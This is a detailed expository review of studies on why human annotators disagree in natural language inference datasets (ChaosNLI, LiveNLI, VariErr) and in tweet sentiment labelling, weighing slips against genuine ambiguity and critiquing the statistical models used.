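The slider makes it hard to compare new judgements with the original labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the three standard labels and collected 100 judgements per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, including the one about Sir James's nod. Another 1,532 items come from a related task in which people choose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events.

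Nie and colleagues chose the SNLI and MNLI items for ChaosNLI from those on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. Such items make up about 15 per cent of SNLI's development set and 16 per cent of MNLI's, so the rates of disagreement in ChaosNLI describe contested items and not NLI as a whole. In a pilot, they also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

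Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so it made little sense to identify careless workers in the usual way, by how often they disagreed with everyone else. Instead, they checked workers against items on which more than 95 per cent of 50 annotators had agreed. New workers had to label five of these correctly, and 39.9 per cent failed. Those who passed practised on another 10 to 12, and about one in ten of the items they later labelled was a hidden check. Workers who fell below 75 per cent on the checks, or got four in a row wrong, could not continue. These rules excluded another 14.1 per cent.

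The remaining workers' accuracy on the checks levelled off at about 92 per cent, so perhaps 8 labels in 100 are slips on an easy item, and probably more on a hard one. A 95 to 5 split may therefore be due entirely to slips, but a 60 to 40 split shows far more disagreement than slips at this rate would produce. Workers who missed a check saw the majority's answer and a reminder to concentrate, which may have taught some of them to answer as they expected others would.

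Two of the SNLI pairs originally had three votes for entailment and two for neutral. In one, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral. In the other, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Here, 50 new annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

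The parachute example is closer to the usual pattern. Jiang and de Marneffe found that one label received more than 80 of the 100 votes on 289 of the 1,599 MNLI items (18 per cent). On 604 items (38 per cent), no label reached 60 votes. On the other 44 per cent, the top label received between 60 and 80.

These splits are also reproducible. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of annotators label 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI, again with 100 labels per item. The two groups produced similar label distributions, and their majorities matched on 94 per cent of the SNLI items and 86 per cent of the MNLI items. The new group's majority matched the original gold label much less often, on 77.5 and 66 per cent respectively. Independent mistakes by 100 annotators would rarely produce a near-even split, let alone twice. But a misunderstanding shared by many workers would show up in both groups,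 especially since both probably came from the same pool.

### Why so many majority labels changed

The new majority differed from the old one on 25.0 per cent of the SNLI items and 31.8 per cent of the MNLI items. This may look like a serious fault in the original labels, but the way Nie and colleagues selected the items makes such a result almost inevitable. Suppose that a share p of people prefer one label and the rest, q = 1 − p, prefer another. The chance that five people vote three to two for the more popular label is 10p³q², and the chance that they vote three to two for the less popular one is 10p²q³. Among all three-to-two votes, the less popular label therefore wins with probability

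p²q³ / (p³q² + p²q³) = q

If 70 per cent of people prefer entailment, 30 per cent of three-to-two votes will favour another label. In Jiang and de Marneffe's sample of MNLI items from ChaosNLI, the leading label received about 65 votes in 100 on average. At that level of agreement, chance alone would change the majority label on roughly a third of the items, even if nobody on the original panels made a mistake.

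Chance may not fully explain the changes in majority label. Among the MNLI items, entailment majorities rose from 513 to 741, while neutral majorities fell from 721 to 583. Among the SNLI items, neutral majorities rose and entailment majorities fell. Nie and colleagues suspect the variety of genres in MNLI is responsible, but differences between the old and new annotators, or between their instructions, may also have favoured particular labels.

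Across the full development sets, the label changes affect 3.8 per cent of SNLI items and 5.1 per cent of MNLI items. These figures are minimums, with every item outside ChaosNLI counted as unchanged. They describe the benchmarks as a whole better than the much higher rates among contested items do.

Nie and colleagues then tested language models of the time, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa, and grouped the NLI items by how far people agreed. The models matched the new majority label on about 90 per cent of the items with the most agreement, but on only about 50 per cent of those with the least. Where people split almost evenly, a few votes decide which answer counts as correct, so a low score on those items is a poor measure of how well a model understands the sentences. Some of the low-agreement items may also be hard for both people and models.

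### What annotators disagree about

Vote counts show that a split is stable but not what causes it. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which cover problems arising from the sentences, the instructions and the annotators. The table lists how often they assigned each category in their 450 items, and how often at least 80 of the 100 annotators still agreed on the items in it.

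| Category | What annotators must decide | Times assigned | 80 or more agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences** | | | |
| Word meaning | How far a word such as "many" extends | 124 | 18% |
| Implicature | Whether to count what a sentence suggests but does not state | 24 | 13% |
| Presupposition | Whether to count what a sentence takes for granted | 12 | 0% |
| Probable inference | Whether a likely conclusion is good enough | 165 | 13% |
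| Imperfect text | What a fragment or misspelt sentence means | 22 | 23% |
| **Instructions** | | | |
| Coreference | Whether both sentences are about the same people or events | 75 | 15% |
| Time | At what moment the hypothesis has to be true | 12 | 25% |
| Questions | What it means for a question to be true | 15 | 20% |
| **Annotators** | | | |
| Small additions | Whether to overlook a minor extra detail | 51 | 25% |
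| High overlap | Whether shared words are enough for entailment | 8 | 0% |

Disagreement can also come from the sentences themselves, for example through presupposition. In one item, the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed." The question assumes that something changed, so contradiction is defensible, and 20 of 100 annotators chose it. But a question is not an assertion, and 76 chose neutral.

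In another pair, the fault is in the instructions. The premise is "Where is art?" and the hypothesis is "What is the place of virtue?" Neither sentence can be true or false, so the task has no correct answer. Fifty-nine annotators chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction, perhaps because they treated the questions as statements with a word swapped.

Annotators ignore some additions in a hypothesis more often than others. Nearly all ignored "said the report", but only 32 of 100 ignored "American" when a hypothesis added it to "current history", and only 7 ignored "all year round" in a hypothesis about hiring windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition more readily the further it is from the main point of the sentence. If so, ignoring an addition reflects a judgement about what matters more than a lapse of attention.

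A split can reflect uncertainty about the world, as it may with Sir James's nod, or uncertainty about what the sentences mean. In one example of the latter, the premise is that certain people cannot restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued, and the hypothesis leaves out "after it is issued". Annotators who read the hypothesis as being about the period after issue can be certain that it is true, while those who read it as being about the period before cannot tell. The share of votes for entailment then measures how many people chose the first reading, not how confident any of them was.

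### Reasons in the annotators' own words

Jiang and de Marneffe had to guess at the annotators' reasons, but Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked for them in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. They recruited 48 native English speakers to relabel 122 MNLI items and explain every choice, with at least 10 people per item. Annotators could choose more than one label. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations. Annotators in earlier collections often had to justify a label they were given, whereas those in LiveNLI explained the labels they chose themselves.

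The explanations showed that annotators can disagree because they are answering different questions about the same sentence, a cause that the original scheme had largely missed. In one example, the premise states that most pundits side with the journalist George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis states that he has a very large following among pundits because of this view. Some annotators focused on the size of the following and disagreed about whether "most pundits" amounts to a very large number. Others took the size for granted and asked whether his view on air strikes was the reason for it. All three labels received substantial support.

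In 28 of the 122 items, Jiang and colleagues found that annotators differed over which part of the hypothesis mattered. They made this a new category, which replaced the two for annotators' habits, so behaviour that had looked like carelessness now counted as a choice. Some of it may still have been carelessness, because a person who never noticed the words "said the report" and a person who judged them unimportant would both choose entailment.

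One of the researchers also sorted the items again with the same scheme, this time using the annotators' explanations. The result agreed only weakly with the earlier guesses (alpha 0.30). Two linguists who had applied the scheme directly to the sentences had agreed with each other more closely (0.69), so vague categories alone probably don't explain the mismatch. The same broad types of disagreement appeared again, but the counts in the table are better evidence of possible reasons for disagreement than of the annotators' actual reasons.

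The explanations also provide direct evidence of mistakes. In six responses, spread over three items, the annotator had clearly misread the sentences, and all six labels differed from everyone else's. That is less than half a per cent of the responses, but it is a minimum, because some misreadings may not show in the explanation, and people who have to write a reason probably read more carefully than people who only choose a label.

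Disagreement also appeared among the 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. In one, the premise mentions that wax models of river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is "Thousands of people come to see the wax models." The original annotators had chosen neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73 per cent of the weight and entailment 23 per cent, because some annotators reasoned that museums attract large crowds. However, the question had also changed. LiveNLI asked whether the statement was "most likely to be true", while ChaosNLI, for example, had asked whether it was "definitely correct". The looser wording encourages this kind of reasoning, so some of the new disagreement may come from the wording rather than the larger panel.

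### The same label for different reasons

Annotators can choose the same label after reading an item differently, so agreement is weaker evidence of a shared understanding than it seems. In one LiveNLI item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 such cases, in about 13 per cent of the items.

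To measure this, *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations into eight types of reason. Six rely on the text: who or what a word refers to, sentence structure, word meaning, implied meaning, information missing from the premise, and logical conflict. The other two rely on everyday facts or on what usually happens. Two people who sorted the same 201 explanations agreed closely (kappa 0.86).

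Hong and colleagues applied the scheme to 1,002 SNLI items, each with three people's explanations for the same label. On 61.2 per cent of the items, the explanations fell into more than one category. The figure was highest for entailment, at 78 per cent, and lowest for neutral, at 48 per cent. An entailment label can rest on many kinds of evidence, whereas a neutral label often means only that the premise does not mention something.

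The 61.2 per cent figure overstates how differently people read the sentences. In one item, a person is standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One person explained that "with" the pile implies near it, and another that if the person is with the pile, they are near it. *LiTEx* puts the first explanation under word meaning and the second under knowledge of the world, although the two people seem to have had the same thought. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, which helps explain why their figure is so much lower.

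In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong and colleagues extended the scheme to items with conflicting labels. They classified the explanations in LiveNLI and in VariErr, the dataset that contains the Tommy item, and compared four annotators from each. When all four chose the same label, pairs of annotators gave the same type of reason 76 per cent of the time in VariErr and 62 per cent in LiveNLI. When the four split two against two, pairs did so 56 per cent of the time in VariErr and 60 per cent in LiveNLI. In LiveNLI, annotators were only slightly more likely to give the same type of reason when all four agreed on the label.

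Some annotators also favoured certain types of reason. One of the four annotators from LiveNLI relied on knowledge of what usually happens in 54 per cent of explanations, while two others did so in 20 and 16 per cent. Someone who readily draws on such knowledge will judge more hypotheses likely or unlikely, and leave fewer open, than someone who sticks to the text. Two such annotators could keep disagreeing without either being careless.

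A vote count does not distinguish defensible judgements from errors, as one item that both groups labelled shows. The premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in the management of government agencies, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. In LiveNLI, three of the four annotators chose contradiction. Two of them argued that an author with relevant knowledge or evidence would probably have realistic hunches, which is a defensible judgement. The third wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." That is a reason for neutral, and the fourth annotator chose neutral for much the same reason, so the third annotator's label looks like an error.

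### How much grammar explains

If a feature of the sentences could predict disagreement, researchers could find contested items without paying 100 people to label each one. Logical words are a natural candidate. In a simple sentence, replacing a word with a more general one preserves truth, so "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark". The word "no" reverses this pattern, so "no dogs bark" implies "no puppies bark" but not "no animals bark". Words such as "not", "every", "few", "most" and "only" can also disrupt the pattern, and annotators who lose track of them might disagree with those who do not.

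Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to check the hypotheses of the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI for words that reverse or block the usual direction of inference. The program found at least one such word in 555 hypotheses and none in the other 2,558. Annotators disagreed somewhat more on the items with such words. A randomly chosen item from that group has higher label entropy than a randomly chosen item from the other group about 64 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

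For individual items, the effect is very small. The sorting explained 3.3 to 3.6 per cent of the variance in entropy. A model with 20 features, including counts of negations and several kinds of quantifier in both sentences, explained 5.0 per cent on unseen items. Using this information to rank an item with above-average disagreement against one with less gave the correct order about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One hypothesis in the first group, "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", is paired with a premise that such offices can be very helpful. It contains none of the disruptive words, yet 25 annotators chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

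Even the small difference between the groups is uncertain. Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand and found that about one in nine of those the program had marked as containing a disruptive word did not contain one. Errors at that rate could account for most of the difference if they fell on the items with the most disagreement. In the 498 items that also appear in VariErr, Choi detected no difference between the groups in the share of labels that annotators later judged to be errors, or in the share of explanations that cited logical conflict.

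The remaining 95 per cent or so of the variance is not necessarily noise, because the program only looked for particular words. It ignored how those words combine in a sentence, what the other words mean, what readers know about the world, and who the readers are. Choi's figures also cannot show whether logical words help separate contested items from easy ones, because ChaosNLI leaves out the items on which the original annotators mostly agreed.

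## How many labels do annotators withdraw when they look again?

The four annotators of VariErr withdrew about one in nine of their answers when they reviewed them at least a month later. Many of the remaining answers still conflicted. With only vote counts and written reasons, an outsider has to decide which labels are mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead asked the annotators themselves.

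The annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. They labelled 500 MNLI items drawn at random from ChaosNLI, all of which an earlier panel had disagreed on. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could also answer "I don't know", and did so 331 times. The first round produced 1,933 pairs of a label and a reason, not counting those answers. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on this round, or roughly three minutes per item.

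In the second round, each annotator saw all the label-reason pairs for an item, including their own, without the annotators' names. For each pair, they judged whether the reason made sense for the label, answering yes, no or "I don't know". This took each annotator about 15 hours, or less than half a minute per pair. Peng (2025), in *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference*, likens the procedure to adjudication, in which annotators discuss their differences and settle on one label. But the VariErr annotators worked separately and did not have to agree.

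In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (inserts printed in advance) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Annotators 1 and 3 chose neutral, because the premise gives a minimum price but no maximum. Annotator 2 chose contradiction, explaining, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." Annotator 4 chose entailment and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", perhaps after misreading cents as dollars.

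On review, all four annotators accepted both reasons for neutral and rejected the reason for entailment. Annotator 2 also rejected the reason for contradiction, but annotators 3 and 4 accepted it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if no annotator who gave it still stands by a reason for it. By this definition, entailment and contradiction are both errors here, and neutral is not. They also report a peer review, which keeps a label and its reason if at least two of the other three annotators accept the pair. Contradiction passes this review, and it is easier to defend than entailment because a price of $5 is hard to believe if preprints cost so little to produce.

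### What remained after the review

Annotators upheld 88.6 per cent of their own pairs. The table counts a pair as withdrawn if its author answered "no" or "I don't know". The lower half of the table counts each label once per item, however many annotators gave it.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of label and reason | 554 | 977 | 402 | 1,933 |
| Upheld by their author | 467 | 916 | 329 | 1,712 |
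| Withdrawn | 16% | 6% | 18% | 11% |
| Distinct labels on items | 263 | 403 | 212 | 878 |
| Left after self-review | 210 | 380 | 159 | 749 |
| Errors by the definition | 20% | 6% | 25% | 15% |

Annotators withdrew neutral labels much less often than entailment or contradiction labels. Annotators who chose neutral usually reasoned that the premise leaves something open, which is easy to stand by later. Those who chose entailment or contradiction had drawn a definite conclusion, and another annotator's reason may expose a gap in it.

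Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6 per cent. But their definition of an error allows at most 129 items, or 25.8 per cent, because only 129 distinct labels were rejected by everyone who gave them. The 188 are probably the items with at least one withdrawn pair, even if another annotator kept the same label. The peer-review figure of 258 items has the same problem, since peers fully rejected only 236 labels.

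A good deal of variation also remained. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which means that at least a quarter of the items still had two or three labels. Even after the stricter peer review, the average was 1.28. The original disagreement therefore included conflicting labels that annotators could defend, as well as labels that they could not.

Agreement between the annotators rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 after self-review, and to 0.69 after peer review. This version of alpha counts partly overlapping sets of labels as partial agreement. Part of the increase occurs because withdrawn labels are no longer compared. In the preprint item, only one of the six pairs among the four annotators agrees at first. Once annotators 2 and 4 withdraw their labels, the two who remain both have neutral, so agreement on the item becomes perfect although nobody has switched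 to neutral.

The rise to 0.50 shows that annotators tended to withdraw labels that their colleagues had not chosen, since deleting labels at random should not raise agreement in this way. The rise to 0.69 is less informative because peer review removes the labels that most colleagues reject, which would increase agreement even if some of those labels were correct.

### Slips, second thoughts and persuasion

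Some withdrawn labels were plainly slips. In one item, the premise is that some people made little effort to convert the local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but annotator 1 also chose entailment, with the reason "Both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand." Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the reason probably belongs to another item. All four annotators, including annotator 1, later rejected this reason.

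Other withdrawals look more like a change of mind. One premise reads "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 first chose neutral because it was unclear whether the students would be delighted. Annotator 2 chose entailment, arguing that savouring something implies delight. On review, annotator 1 rejected both reasons given for neutral, including their own, and accepted annotator 2's reason for entailment. Annotators 3 and 4 still accepted annotator 1's original reason. Annotator 1 may have noticed what "savor" implies only on the second reading, or may have given up a good interpretation after reading annotator 2's argument.

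Other experiments suggest that showing people reasons or answers can change their labels considerably. In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve trainee annotators labelled remarks from discussions of chess puzzles. Their agreement with a set of reference labels rose from 65 to 92 per cent after they saw those labels, and the paper warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), seeing explanations generated by ChatGPT made annotators agree more with one another about which social media posts were sponsored, but it also made them label more posts as sponsored.

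Persuasion can improve a label, because a colleague's reason can point out a word that the annotator missed. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which exchanging reasons made crowd workers more accurate, but also research in which people aligned their opinions partly out of appeasement. Annotators in VariErr had little cause to appease anyone, since the reasons were anonymous and nobody had to reach agreement. They also did not always move towards the majority. The annotator who withdrew contradiction from the Tommy item also rejected all the reasons for entailment and neutral. Still, a plausible argument can persuade people even when it is anonymous, and VariErr had no comparison group that reviewed its labels without seeing other people's reasons.

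ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, provides a partial check because its annotators had not seen the reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 distinct labels by how many of the 100 people had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors by their definition, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Persuasion within the group of four can't explain this difference, so the review identified labels that are unusual outside the group too. But at least one annotator still stood by each of the other 65, so rarity alone doesn't show that a label is a mistake.

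Peers' judgments suggest that withdrawal is better evidence of error for some labels than for others. When annotators withdrew an entailment or contradiction label, their peers had usually rejected the pair too, but peers upheld 35 of the 61 neutral pairs that annotators withdrew. Peers also rejected another 92 neutral pairs that the original annotators continued to defend.

Annotators can also withdraw a correct label because the reason given for it is poor, since they were judging whether the reason made sense for the label. In the Jesuit item, annotator 2 supported contradiction by writing "They did not try to expand their territory." This leaves out the more important point about conversion, and on review annotator 2 answered "I don't know". The label-reason pair counts as withdrawn, although contradiction is clearly right. The label survived because other annotators had given better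 reasons for it, but it would have been counted as an error if annotator 2 had been its only supporter.

The definition can also miss mistakes, because someone who misunderstood the task will probably uphold the same labels. Accepting a reason on review is also easier than choosing the same label again from scratch. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowd workers to label NLI items twice, the workers changed about 27 per cent of their labels. The items and people were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but many annotators may be able to defend a label that they would not choose again. The review therefore measures only whether annotators still find their labels acceptable.

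Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested the definition another way in *EVADE*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on VariErr's labels, with and without the errors, and compared the models' predictions with the votes of 100 people on 550 other ChaosNLI items. Removing the errors made the predictions worse. Divergence from the human label distributions rose from 0.170 to 0.251 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.247 for RoBERTa, where zero is a perfect match.

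The withdrawn labels may still have been wrong. Zuo and colleagues split the training target equally among the labels an item retained. For the preprint item, the target was one third for each label before the review and 100 per cent neutral after it. Their measure heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a label some people chose, so the more spread-out target has an advantage even if one of its labels came from a misreading. The crowd's votes also include slips. The result shows only that the labels four trained annotators can still defend are not necessarily a better guide to how 100 crowd workers will vote.

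VariErr contains only contested items, so its withdrawal rate cannot be applied to MNLI as a whole. Within VariErr, withdrawals were spread across items about as widely as chance would predict. If annotators had withdrawn the same number of pairs at random, about 187 items would have contained at least one withdrawn pair, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues report 188. This fits occasional slips, or differences in how strictly annotators judge their own work, better than a small set of items that confused everyone.

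### A measurement model of the same data

Chew and colleagues used VariErr to try to separate such causes statistically. Their approach comes from psychology and survey research, where an observed answer is treated as a true value plus error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they write the tendency to give the correct label as

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

μ is the item's true label, β its difficulty, ρ the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ temporary influences such as fatigue. A standard S-shaped function converts the total into a probability. Since μ and β both depend only on the item, votes alone cannot separate them, and the models that Chew and colleagues fit do not estimate both.

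To allow for human label variation, they replace the single truth with one for each annotator:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δ, is the stable difference between annotator i's interpretation of item j and the shared interpretation. If δ is always zero, all annotators are trying to give the same correct label. If it is large, two annotators can give different labels, each correct under that annotator's own interpretation.

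Chew and colleagues fitted one model for each view of truth. In the shared-truth model, the consensus is the label whose reasons received the most "yes" judgements, and any other label is an error. In the individual-truth model, a label is an error if the annotator who gave it rejects their own pair on review. Both models count contradiction in the preprint item as an error. Only the shared-truth model counts entailment in the item about human misery as an error, because neutral has more support but annotator 2 still stands by entailment.

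The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others (odds ratio 9.05). For a typical annotator, the probability rose from about 6 to 35 per cent. But annotators were less likely to withdraw their own label on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68), with the probability falling from about 8 to 6 per cent. Text features such as sentence length and the share of words that appear in both premise and hypothesis predicted little in either model. Chew and colleagues conclude that annotators find their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagree.

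That may be true, but the two odds ratios are weak evidence for it, because Chew and colleagues did not measure ambiguity independently of departures from consensus. They called an item ambiguous if at least one annotator accepted a reason for a second label. Somebody must have given that second label, and at most one of the accepted labels can be the consensus, so every ambiguous item has at least one departure. An unambiguous item has a departure only if somebody gave a label that nobody, including that annotator, accepted on review. The higher rate of departures on ambiguous items therefore follows largely from the definition.

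The lower rate of withdrawn labels has a similar problem. When only one annotator supports an item's second label, the item counts as ambiguous if that annotator upholds the label and unambiguous if they withdraw it. Annotators' decisions to stand by their labels therefore partly determine which items count as ambiguous. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity variable comes from the annotations and call it descriptive, but they interpret the 0.68 as if the variable described the items independently of the annotations.

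The estimate of passing influences, such as fatigue or distraction, is also doubtful. Measuring them requires the same person to label the same item on several occasions. Chew and colleagues instead scored each original label twice and treated the two scores as separate occasions. The first score counts any departure from the consensus as an error. The second does not count a departure as an error if the annotator later rejected the reason for the label. Under these rules, entailment in the preprint item is an error on the first occasion and correct on the second, although the annotator gave it only once. The small difference between occasions in the model therefore reflects the two scoring rules, not passing influences.

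### Does each annotator have a separate truth?

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared truth. Their most direct test uses the judgements that annotators made about one another's pairs as well as their own. It models the probability that a judge accepts a pair:

logit P(accept) = α + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α is the average level of acceptance. The other terms describe how acceptance varies with who gave the label, who is judging it, the item, and the pairing of labeller and judge. The larger a term's variance, the more acceptance varies with that source.

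| Source of variation | Variance | If there is one shared truth | If there are individual truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | Much the largest | Much smaller than labeller and labeller–judge pair |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Small | Large |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | Small | Large |
| Judge | 1.16 | Small | May be large |

The paper's criterion for individual truths is that the labeller and labeller–judge variances should be much larger than the item variance. This criterion fails, because the item variance is about four times the labeller–judge variance and more than forty times the labeller variance. The criterion for one shared truth also fails, because the judge variance is even larger than the item variance. Chew and colleagues allow for mixtures of individual and shared truths, and a mixture describes these numbers better than their conclusion does.

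The large judge variance shows that some annotators were much stricter reviewers than others. At the average level of acceptance, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76 per cent of pairs, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97 per cent. Chew and colleagues count such differences as a sign of lasting personal stances. But a strict judge may agree with a lenient one about what a premise means and simply demand a better reason.

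Strictness also affects how to interpret the results of the individual-truth model. In that model, annotators differed widely in how often they disowned their labels (a variance of 1.41), and there was almost no difference between items. Chew and colleagues attribute this to stable annotator tendencies. However, each annotator in that model judges only their own labels, so it cannot distinguish people who gave worse labels from people who reviewed their labels more strictly. The model of all the judgements can separate the two, and it shows a large difference between judges and hardly any between labellers. Most of the variation in withdrawals therefore probably comes from how strictly annotators reviewed their labels.

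This makes the overall withdrawal rate less certain than you would expect from 1,933 pairs. Under the individual-truth model, an annotator one standard deviation below average would withdraw about 2 per cent of their labels, and an annotator one standard deviation above would withdraw about 21 per cent. Four other annotators could easily have produced a rate well above or below 11 per cent. Four people are also too few to measure how much annotators in general differ. Under the usual assumptions, the 95 per cent interval for a variance based on four people runs from less than half the estimate to more than ten times it.

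The labeller–judge variance of 0.23 is the most direct evidence for individual truths, since it shows that some annotators accepted certain colleagues' reasons more readily than others did. But it could have other explanations. In four of the 16 combinations, annotators judged their own reasons, and people may favour their own reasons or recognise their own wording. Chew and colleagues also point out that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying too heavily on overlapping words.

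The annotators preferred different labels and also had recognisable ways of explaining them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, a program given one label and its reason identified which of the four annotators had written it about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it combined 50 answers by the same person, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Some of this reflects writing style, although the annotators remained recognisable after the researchers removed the style features they had measured. The annotators' habits could come from different but reasonable standards for what follows from a sentence, or from the same mistake made repeatedly.

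## Is disagreement about the sentiment of tweets error or ambiguity?

Disagreement about the sentiment of tweets comes from both error and ambiguity, in proportions that depend heavily on who did the labelling. Careful annotators often disagree about whether a tweet expresses enough feeling to count as positive or negative, and on many tweets either answer is defensible. But some large collections also contain labels from annotators who were inconsistent when they labelled the same tweet more than once. The evidence is less direct than for NLI, because researchers usually have vote counts, repeated labels or timestamps for tweets, but not the annotators' reasons.

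### Five votes per tweet

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues built the McGill dataset of 7,026 English tweets, mostly about sport, food, media and consumer technology. They left out tweets with links or images, so annotators judged only the text. Each of the 181 crowd workers had answered at least 8 of 10 test questions correctly, and had to score at least 80 per cent on hidden test questions that made up a tenth of their work.

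All five annotators agreed on 34.4 per cent of the tweets, four agreed on 29.7 per cent and three on 28.0 per cent. On the other 7.9 per cent, no label got more than two votes. All five labels matched much more often in SNLI and MNLI, on about 58 per cent of the validated pairs, though annotators there chose among three labels, not four.

Disagreement was concentrated on particular tweets. All five labels were the same on about 34 per cent of the tweets, while 30 per cent had exactly one dissenting label and 36 per cent had two or more. If each label had a 19 per cent chance of being a slip, whatever the tweet, the share with full agreement would also be about 34 per cent, but 41 per cent would have exactly one dissenting label and 25 per cent would have two or more. A few careless workers would not cause this concentration unless they tended to label the same tweets as one another.

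The contested tweets also express more feeling. "Objective" was the majority label on 78 per cent of the unanimous tweets, but on only 50 per cent of those with three matching votes. In one tweet that drew three votes for objective and two for negative, the writer mocks a 15-year-old for owning an iPhone X and asks what she will do with so much power. People can easily disagree about whether teasing counts as negative sentiment. But annotators who clicked "objective" whenever in doubt would produce the same pattern, because they would agree with the others on plain tweets and disagree on emotional ones.

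The instructions recommended the label "complicated" for tweets with mixed or ambiguous sentiment, but a majority chose it for only 62 tweets, or 0.9 per cent. All five annotators agreed on it for only one tweet, whose writer finds the iPhone 6s big and hard to use but still likes it. Annotators recognised openly mixed feelings but rarely reported other kinds of ambiguity. Perhaps readers usually settle on one interpretation without noticing the others, so the ambiguity appears only when someone compares their answers. The screening may also have discouraged annotators from using the label. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues tried test questions with "complicated" as the right answer, but dropped them after good annotators protested, so from then on "complicated" was always a wrong answer on test questions.

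In *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the text of about 3,500 tweets from the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. For 1,106 of the tweets, no label won a majority of votes. Two of the researchers read every tweet and judged whether something in it made it hard to label. One person tweeted that Trump was winning but also acting like a clown. Another refused to take either candidate seriously until the moderator asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

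Räbiger and colleagues found such a cause in 70 per cent of the contested tweets and in 12 per cent of the others. They suggest poor labels as one explanation for the disagreement about the remaining 327 contested tweets, which looked straightforward. The 70/30 split doesn't measure how much of the disagreement was ambiguity and how much was error, because annotators can misread an ambiguous tweet too, and some causes, such as a reference that requires background knowledge, make a tweet hard only for people who lack that knowledge.

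Collecting more votes resolved little of the disagreement. When Räbiger and colleagues doubled the votes on 1,000 tweets from four to eight, the contested share fell only from 33 to 28 per cent. Even this drop may be partly a mathematical effect of having more votes, since annotators who are evenly divided between two labels tie 38 per cent of the time with four votes and 27 per cent with eight.

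### Discarding contested tweets

Researchers have often deleted contested tweets. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues report that the makers of STS-Gold, which has three labels per tweet, removed the 794 of 3,000 tweets (26.5 per cent) without unanimous labels because they did not want "noisy data". Most studies that use an older collection of tweets about a debate between Barack Obama and John McCain drop the 33.6 per cent on which fewer than two-thirds of the annotators agreed. The organisers of SemEval's 2013 and 2014 competitions removed tweets without a majority label, without reporting how many. STS-Gold's rule would have removed about half of the McGill dataset, since three labels picked at random from each tweet's five all match on only 49 per cent of the tweets.

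Some recent datasets keep the contested tweets. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets, a fourth annotator chooses the final label whenever the first three disagree, but the final label alone does not show that anyone disagreed. In *Annotations for Exploring Food Tweets From Multiple Aspects* (2024), twelve people labelled 500 tweets. The vote was tied on 21 of them, and for those, either of the tied labels counts as correct.

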